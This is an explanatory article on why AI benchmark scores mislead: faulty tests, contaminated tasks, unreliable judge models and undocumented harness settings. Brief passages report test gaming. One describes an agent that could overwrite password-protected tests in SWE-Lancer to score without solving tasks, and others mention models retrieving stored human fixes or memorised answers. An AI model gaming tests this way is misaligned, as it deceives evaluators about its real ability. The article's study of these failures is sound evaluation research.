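The first part of the checklist covers task validity. Benchmark makers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and ideally write an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. The second part covers outcome validity, with checks that depend on the type of grader. If the grader searches a reply for a certain phrase, the makers should confirm that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. If it runs tests, they should measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If it is a judge model, they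 should compare its verdicts with people's. The third part covers reporting, including whether the makers admit the benchmark's weaknesses and estimate how much they matter.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. The researchers also used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench. They measured the effect of several faults by experiment:

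| Benchmark | What the agent does | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Adds features to software | The agent can overwrite the tests, although they are in a password-protected archive | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in their numbers but not in their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
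| CVE-Bench | Attacks vulnerable websites | The grader looks for a SLEEP command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Operates a web browser | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 problems | 28 points too low for one agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure is the score a cheating agent could get, whereas the KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system wrote.

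One item on the checklist is to verify test cases by hand. Zhu and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark that did so, but its manual verification missed a lot.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, and reported the results in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

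The company selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't specify. OpenAI calls these tests narrow. For example, one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to produce diagrams that show a program's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which was written for the original repair, but that name isn't in the task description. A model could repair the diagrams correctly, give its function another name, and fail because the import fails.

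Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One sympy task describes a single bug, in which `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, sometimes misses the root zero. But the original fix dealt with three separate reports about that function, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

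The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which is more than three times the share the audit found.

The 16.4% figure is a minimum because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. Few of those tasks probably have tests that reject correct repairs, since o3 passed them consistently, but many could have tests that accept incorrect ones. A lenient test makes a task easier to pass, so o3 would tend to pass it every time, which would keep the task out of the sample.

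An audit that examines only failures can only raise scores, because each mistake it finds either turns a failure into a pass or removes a task that models tend to fail. Such an audit misses incorrect patches that pass the tests. Zhu and colleagues report that these patches made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard wrong.

The audit still gave OpenAI good reason to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

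### Looking for memorised answers

OpenAI's second reason was that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, so it had evidently learned about the change in training. Besides lowering scores overall, a narrow or wide test therefore gives an advantage to models that remember the project.

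To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI built an automated probe in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the human-written fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. OpenAI staff then read the examples the company published.

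The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had prior exposure to the repair. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task and a request to recite it, yet it described the bug and reproduced the repair, including the line numbers, which is hard to explain without such exposure. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the model received a hint containing about half of the repair. The hint said that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and the model produced the correct repair, which also checks for a missing password.

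The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The model quoted several lines of code and a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the human fix deleted those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix, and GPT-5 had already said in its question what the fix was meant to stop. The model had clearly memorised part of Astropy, though it could have done so without seeing the solution.

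OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions, and its examples support this for at least GPT-5.2 and Gemini. It also made the stronger claim that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, but it did not publish the number of contaminated tasks or estimate how many points models gained from memorization.

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, rejects the general argument that benchmarks built from public data are invalid. In a post on X, Press (2026) pointed out that models score close to 0% when such benchmarks first appear, which he took as evidence that they don't memorise the answers. He has a point about early models, since the first ones tested on SWE-bench failed almost every task even though the repairs were already public. But those failures don't show that later models gained nothing from memory,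 and the faults in the tests are a separate problem.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to test models on complex problems like those in business software. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, sometimes with a description of the interface. Such a description could have told a model to name its function `get_annotation`. People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench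 Pro* that its public dashboard would track the benchmark.

The day after OpenAI made its recommendation, a critic objected in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the requested feature. The auditor had reported a problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

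In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code and environment. They could run the tests and study how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The review classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

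In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming their own opinions from the problem statement, the tests and the human-written fix before looking at the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults included tests that were too strict, hidden requirements, misleading instructions and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

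Models can pass broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, which leaves about 36 or more passes on tasks with a different main fault. On those, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the repair, or copied it. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models found the solution in the project's stored history.

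The estimate of 30% is also uncertain because the other 445 tasks got no deeper review. If one in ten of those was broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. The filter most likely missed lenient tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts and a lenient test produces few failures. That might be why the forum post, which used a random sample, found so many more of them. But one person did that audit, using their own standard of leniency.

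The engineers could also have judged too many tasks broken, because they saw only tasks that a filter had marked as suspicious. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling them would have shown both how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often engineers call a seemingly sound task broken, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI sells coding models, so it had an interest in how these benchmarks ranked them. The Decoder suggested a strategic motive for the February announcement, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. In July, the Chinese news report *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (Sina, 2026) relayed complaints that OpenAI had turned against SWE-Bench Pro just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench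 Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

The timing does look convenient, but the forum post had criticised SWE-Bench Pro months earlier, and Artificial Analysis had dropped it for its own reasons. Both audits also meant admitting a mistake, because OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The pylint and sympy examples are easy to confirm because the code is public.

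The totals are harder to confirm. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Without task labels like those OpenAI released in 2024, Scale AI can't easily correct its benchmark and outsiders can't check whether the engineers were too harsh. Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the audit.

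### Judge models

Many tasks have no test suite. When an agent plans a trip or writes a report, there are too many good results for a program to recognise them all. Benchmark makers often grade such tasks with a judge model, which can accept an unexpected answer but may give different verdicts on the same answer.

LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks in which an agent chooses and uses software tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) reports 23 runs of it with the same agent and settings. The agent passed 55 tasks (57.9%) in the worst run and 73 (76.8%) in the best, and its average score across all runs was 69.4%.

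The default grader calls a judge model twice per task. In the first call, the judge reads the task and lists key points a good solution should cover. In the second, it grades the attempt against that list. Because the judge writes a new list every time, the standard can be stricter in one run than in the next. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the grader uses them only if the first call fails.

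Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that the agent also behaves differently from run to run, so the judge does not account for all of the 18.9-point spread. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Real tasks should produce less variation, since an agent passes some almost always and others almost never, but the observed standard deviation was 5.4 points. Something may have shifted many verdicts in the same direction within a run, though 23 runs are too few to be sure. To measure how much of the variation comes from the judge, researchers would have to save one set of attempts and grade it repeatedly.

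A stable grader can still be wrong. The same researchers had three experts review 496 attempts on LiveMCPBench and three other tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate was highest on LiveMCPBench, at 30.5%. But it was higher on BFCL, which grades with ordinary code (20%), than on MCP-Atlas, which uses a judge model (13.5%).

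Graders written in ordinary code make mistakes when their developers did not foresee a correct answer or got the answer wrong. In one customer service task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and replied $708. The grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and recorded a failure. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without arranging the returns, and the grader accepted this because the database was in the expected state.

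### When the judge is weaker than the model

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026), Ballon, Algaba and colleagues studied Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems. They corrected the problem statements and set aside 247 problems that a grader can't check against a single answer, such as those asking for a proof. Five models then attempted the remaining 4,181, and two judges graded every answer: Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators had trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

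Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the judge but not when Omni-Judge was. The judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking slightly higher. So at least one of the judges did not grade all models alike.

To see which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. They set aside 14 cases in which the problem or its answer key was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to see that two expressions were equal. For one problem the key gives a sum:

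min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1)

GPT-5 answered with n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4 both formulas give 7, and the mathematicians confirmed that they always agree. GPT-5 mini worked out that the formulas were equivalent, but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because they looked different.

The 96.4% figure covers only cases in which the judges disagreed. They agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so the figure does not mean that Omni-Judge is wrong nearly all the time. It also does not show that GPT-5 mini is reliable, because the mathematicians did not examine the cases in which the judges agreed, and two judges can make the same mistake.

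They did so on some of the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside. Sixty-one problems had lost a picture, and for 28 of them GPT-5 correctly replied that it could not answer without the missing information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A better judge can also follow a bad answer key more faithfully. When GPT-5 found a complete solution to a problem whose key listed only some of the answers, GPT-5 mini rejected it, because its instructions were to trust the key.

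### Agents that use a computer

Graders have a particularly hard job when an agent clicks through websites or desktop programs, because there are often several good ways to reach a goal. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 public run records that five benchmarks had scored as failures:

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
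|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The agents had completed the task in 16 cases. In one, an agent listed the right five book recommendations, but WebArena rejected the answer. In seven others, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and some AssistantBench agents ran into search engines that were down or required proof that the user was human.

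The samples are small, so the rates for individual benchmarks are rough, and even the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The overall rate is also a share of failures, so its effect on a score depends on how often agents fail. If an agent passed 60 of 100 tasks, these rates would imply that about four of its 40 failures were really passes and that two tasks should not have counted. Its score would rise from 60% to about 65.5%. But Dong and colleagues did not examine successes, so they can't say how many passes an audit would overturn.

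Their labels are also open to dispute. Two AI models reviewed all 150 records, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case in which the AI models disagreed. In this harder subset, one group judged 13.5% of the official verdicts to be wrong, and the other 20.2%. Without the screenshots, one AI reviewer found 8 cases in which correct work had been rejected instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

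### Calibrating a grader

A benchmark maker can catch many of these faults by giving the grader work whose quality is already known. The reference solution should pass, and an empty submission should fail unless doing nothing is the right response. Valid alternative solutions are more revealing, and Dong and colleagues recommend that a grader accept every solution the task statement allows and that its makers test this with both good and bad examples. For a coding task, the makers could ask a few programmers to solve the problem from the description without seeing the tests. Anyone who gave the pylint function a different name would have exposed the fault. To find lenient tests, the makers can remove one required feature from a correct solution and see whether it still passes.

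They also need to know how the grader performs on real attempts. For this, people should label a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures without seeing the grader's verdicts. The corrected score is then:

corrected score = reported score × share of passes that are right + (1 − reported score) × share of failures that are wrong

Suppose a model scores 70%. Reviewers read 100 passes and find that 6 are wrong, then read 100 failures and find that 15 are wrong. The corrected score is 0.70 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 70.3%. Nearly 9% of the verdicts were wrong, but the errors almost cancelled out. If the reviewers had read only the failures, they would have raised the score to 74.5%, which is less accurate than the original 70%.

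The makers should repeat this for several models, because a grader may grade some more strictly than others, as Omni-Judge did. They should also repeat it when models improve, since a judge that grades easy answers correctly may misgrade harder ones.

Giving a judge model less to decide can limit the damage it does. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which ordinary code checks the facts, such as whether a file exists or a calendar entry has changed. The judge rates only qualities like the clarity of a reply, and it can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 95.5% of the verdicts, and all 19 errors were rejections of work that the experts accepted. This is encouraging, but the researchers were evaluating their own benchmark, and its tasks may be easier to grade than those of the benchmarks they criticised. When a judge has to decide more, Ballon and colleagues suggest using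 several judges for disputed answers and allowing verdicts other than right and wrong, so that a model can get credit for pointing out that a picture is missing.

Human labelling takes less time than one might expect. The expert review of 496 attempts at tool use took 89 hours of work, or about 11 minutes per attempt. At that rate, labelling 100 passes and 100 failures would take about 36 hours for each model.

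## Prompts, scaffolds and settings: the software between the model and the test

Even with sound tasks and a reliable grader, a score depends on the software that connects the model to the test. This software determines what the model reads, which tools it has, how much it can write and which part of its output counts as the answer. Readers often learn about these settings only when two published scores for the same model differ.

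### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, the company Hugging Face ran a public table of scores called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's model LLaMA scored much lower there on the MMLU benchmark than in the paper that introduced the model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running MMLU: the original from the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM, and a harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

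All three programs put five worked examples in the prompt, which make a model more likely to reply with a letter. The wording of the prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's harness, for instance, left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:". The programs also identified the model's answer in different ways.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The original program took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the model's answer. HELM took the most probable of all tokens, so a model whose most probable token was "Zygote" got no credit, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three.

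EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, including its text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This can favour short answers. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each gets 0.25, while an answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each gets only 0.11. An evaluator can correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, and in this example the longer answer then scores higher.

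| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by 7.8 points in the original program but lost to it by 3.9 in EleutherAI's. Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the answer rule separately, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the change.

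None of these methods is obviously right. Looking only at the four letters, for example, may help weak models too much, because it rules out every other reply. Volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Two MMLU scores from "the EleutherAI harness" may therefore come from different versions, and a reader needs to know which version produced each before comparing them.

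In 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* compared developers' own MMLU scores with runs that used the same five examples for every model and, except for Claude, the same prompt. It published every prompt and prediction. But a standard prompt still involves arbitrary choices. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, found that even reordering the answer options can change a leaderboard's ranking.

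### Nine settings in eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Much of this software remains undocumented, according to a September 2026 audit of eight benchmarks of cybersecurity knowledge. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on the benchmarks and compared the documentation with the released code on nine settings for each benchmark, making 72 checks. The documentation and code agreed in 28 checks. In 36, the documentation did not define the setting, and in the other 8, the published materials contradicted each other. Someone working from the documentation alone could not reproduce 61% of the settings.

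The table shows how many benchmarks documented each setting consistently, with one of the larger effects that the researchers measured.

| Setting | Documented consistently | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | 4 of 8 | Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% with a confusing template; unaffected models had a median of 91.9% |
| Chat formatting | 2 of 8 | Not measured separately |
| Temperature and sampling | 3 of 8 | Primus-Merged: 17.2% or 57.2% |
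| Maximum output length | 1 of 8 | GPT-5.4: 0.3% or 81.4% |
| Stop sequence | 0 of 8 | Qwen3.6: 0% or 85.9% |
| Answer extraction | 6 of 8 | Primus-Merged: 0.3% or 80.0% |
| Scoring rule | 6 of 8 | Qwen3.6: 32% or 62% |
| Treatment of unreadable answers | 1 of 8 | Gemma-4: 100% or 0.2% |
| Combining tasks into one score | 5 of 8 | Not measured separately |

The confusing template told models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X". Some copied the X, and others wrote almost nothing.

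Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that three popular evaluation libraries default to temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. It also reports Epoch AI's finding that one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

The maximum output length and the stop sequence determine when a model has to stop writing. One benchmark allowed only five tokens, enough for a few letters, but the server that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The harness then graded the error messages, and the model scored 0.3% because some letters in them happened to match the answer key. Another benchmark cut off each reply at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced while it was still reasoning. To recover the model's score,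 the researchers removed the stop sequence, allowed longer replies and deleted the reasoning before grading.

Extraction is the step that finds the answer in a reply. On the same replies, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. On one task, Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to 2 of 1,000 questions, and both were correct. It scored 100% if the harness ignored unreadable answers and 0.2% if it counted them as wrong.

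Worked examples also affect scores. On one task, scores differed by up to 40 points depending on whether the prompt included examples, included none or asked the model to reason step by step. Part of the difference arose because the program that extracted the answers read only the last line of each reply.

The disagreement between scoring methods behind the MMLU dispute also persists. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it had to write its answer and 86.6% when the harness compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 did better when it wrote its answer, scoring 85.9%, than when the harness compared probabilities, where it scored 59.2%.

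These are extreme cases. The choice of extraction rule changed the typical affected model's score by 1.3 points, and the choice between written answers and probabilities changed it by 2.8. But a reader who sees only one score can't tell whether it is typical or extreme.

### What happened when the settings were the same

Berriche and colleagues then ran every benchmark in one harness with standard settings, as far as each benchmark allowed. The average score rose on all eight, by 1.3 to 32.9 points. They gave models credit for correct answers in an unexpected format, because none of the benchmarks was meant to test formatting. This probably accounts for much of the increase.

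Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4, but the published rank changes put it first on the five-token benchmark before standardisation. With its original score of 0.3% there, it would have risen from last place to first.

The most striking reversal was on MMLU's computer security questions, where the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so the order was partly reversed. This result deserves some caution because there are only 100 of these questions, and the "original" ranking used written answers, whereas MMLU's official program compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The five-token benchmark, which has 2,189 questions, provides stronger evidence. The correlation there was 0.03, so the old ranking barely predicted the new one.

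The standard settings also involve choices. The harness used a judge model to extract and grade answers, and other researchers could reasonably treat partial credit or unreadable answers differently. But the rankings still changed when the researchers applied one fixed extraction rule to both the old and the new replies, so the judge model doesn't fully explain the change.

### What a scaffold adds

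Agents need all these settings, plus several that the audit of question-and-answer benchmarks did not cover. A model has no memory between calls except what the scaffold sends back to it. The scaffold also determines what happens after an error and when the attempt ends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes developers for rarely disclosing these choices.

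Adding tools can raise or lower an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where reducing an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In another case, adding one search tool raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about two points, enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

Retries need a clear definition because resending a request after a server error only replaces a lost reply, while giving the model another attempt at the task makes the test easier. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, two independent attempts give it a 75% chance of at least one success, and its expected score rises to 75% if the scaffold can tell which attempt worked.

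Limits on steps, tokens or time also affect scores, because an attempt that runs out of time usually counts as a failure even if the model was close to a solution. CAIS publishes its SWE-bench Pro limit of 100 minutes per task.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with SEAL, a standard scaffold for comparing models, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Zhang and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard that the company Morph maintains. If both runs covered the 731 public tasks, the model solved about 69 more of them with Claude Code.

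The 45.9% is the model's score with the same scaffold as its competitors. The 55.4% is more relevant to a programmer who plans to use Claude Code. Both can be correct measurements, although the flaws in the benchmark's tests affect both. We can't tell from the two scores which feature of Claude Code made the difference, because the scaffolds differ in their tools, how they run code and what they show the model.

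A scaffold can also raise a score by leaving the human-written fixes where the model can find them, as some scaffolds did in tests by CAIS. When CAIS hid the projects' stored history, blocked GitHub and ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain scaffold called Terminus-2, the model scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% that Anthropic had reported.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. The agent gets credit for each level it completes, but less if it needs more moves than people did. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a best score of 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize calls scaffolds harnesses.

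The Standard harness is the same for models from every company. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but only what the model writes in its notes carries forward to the next request. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
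|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. When effort levels match, the gap is 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 at "high". The adapter runs also cost less, so lower spending does not explain the lower scores. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning probably has to redo less of it on each turn.

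Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other companies' models in the Standard harness. Its 99.9% shows what it can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

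Sol also seems to do better when it keeps its reasoning. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) cites a score of 38.3 for Sol in a simple scaffold that keeps its reasoning, and scores of 100 in scaffolds that people had helped to develop. Those scores are for the benchmark's public games, while the 7.8% is for its semi-private ones, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the scaffold contributed.

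Comparisons with people also depend on the scaffold. OpenAI quotes an ARC Prize official as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result comes from the Provider Adapter, a detail missing from the quotation. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a third scaffold, but it treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such tools.

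### A common scaffold or the developer's best

A common scaffold lets an outside evaluator compare models under the same conditions, which makes a difference between two scores easier to attribute to the models. It also prevents a company from raising its own model's score by giving it a better scaffold.

But the same conditions can suit some models better than others. CAIS compared Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI:

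| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

GPT-5.4 beat the nano version by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex CLI. Someone deciding whether the larger model is worth its price could reach opposite conclusions from the two results. Model developers don't always report higher scores than outside evaluators do. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

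Testing a model with the developer's best scaffold measures how much the model can do with good software built around it. Customers may care about this more than about a fair comparison between models. It also matters for safety, because a test with a poor scaffold can miss a dangerous ability that someone else could bring out with a better one.

A high score may reflect months of engineering, some of it aimed at the benchmark. Lehmann and Vahdati had AI models build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice after seeing results from five games. Scores rose by an average of 8.4 points on those games but by only 2.8 on twenty others, and the smaller gain could have been chance. People who adjust a scaffold while watching their score on a public test can overfit it to that test in the same way.

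Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as one valid method but also propose running every model in every scaffold. The variation in scores then has three parts:

total variance = variance between models' averages + variance between scaffolds' averages + interaction

The remaining variance is the interaction, which arises when a scaffold helps some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues quote results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that show no interaction. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The models differ by 22 points in both scaffolds, and the scaffolds differ by 34 points for both models, so the variance is 121 between models, 289 between scaffolds and zero for the interaction. The scaffold changes the scores a great deal but not the gap between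 the models, whereas the GPT-5.4 results above show a strong interaction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. This finding depends on which scaffolds and models are compared. Adding a poor scaffold increases the variance between scaffolds, and comparing only similar models reduces the variance between models. Their evidence supports disclosing the scaffold more strongly than it supports a general claim about which matters more.

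### Bugs in the harness

Some differences between scores come from mistakes in the software. To learn which problems recur, Zhao and colleagues selected their 57 popular, open-source harnesses from a community list and 25 keyword searches on GitHub. They collected 19,638 bug reports, feature requests and questions. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 377 and checked a language model against those labels before it labelled the rest. About 84% of these (16,560) concerned running an evaluation.

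Missing features caused 24.3% of these problems, poor documentation 20.3%, and missing checks on inputs and outputs 17.2%. Code that ran normally but calculated the wrong result accounted for 8.3%, or about 1,370 reports.

One library offered a measure of how well a model outlines objects in images, but its code left out false positives and so calculated a different measure. A bug in EleutherAI's harness once gave a model nearly perfect scores on a set of summarisation tasks, and it was discovered only when a user compared the scores with published ones. The same harness also scored one model at 61.5% or 7.0% on a trivia test, depending on which software ran the model.

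The study probably underestimates the share of wrong calculations. People report a crash because it stops their work, but they may never question a plausible score. The study also counts reports without weighing their severity, and harnesses with many users contribute more reports. Its results are better evidence of what users complain about than of how many published scores are wrong.

### What a stranger needs to repeat a run

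Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing a record of the settings for each task, because tasks within one benchmark can use different ones. Agent benchmarks need extra entries for the scaffold. At a minimum, a stranger would need:

1. The benchmark's version and the exact list of tasks in the run.
2. The model's full identifier, its reasoning effort, the date, and the company or software that served it.
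3. The complete prompt, including system instructions, chat formatting and worked examples in order.
4. The temperature and other sampling settings, the maximum length of a reply and any stop sequence.
5. The harness and scaffold, with their exact versions and any changes the evaluator made.
6. The tools and network access that the model had, and any files the evaluator hid from it.
7. What the scaffold carried from one step to the next, and how it shortened long histories.
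8. The limits on steps, tokens, time and money, and what happened when an attempt reached one.
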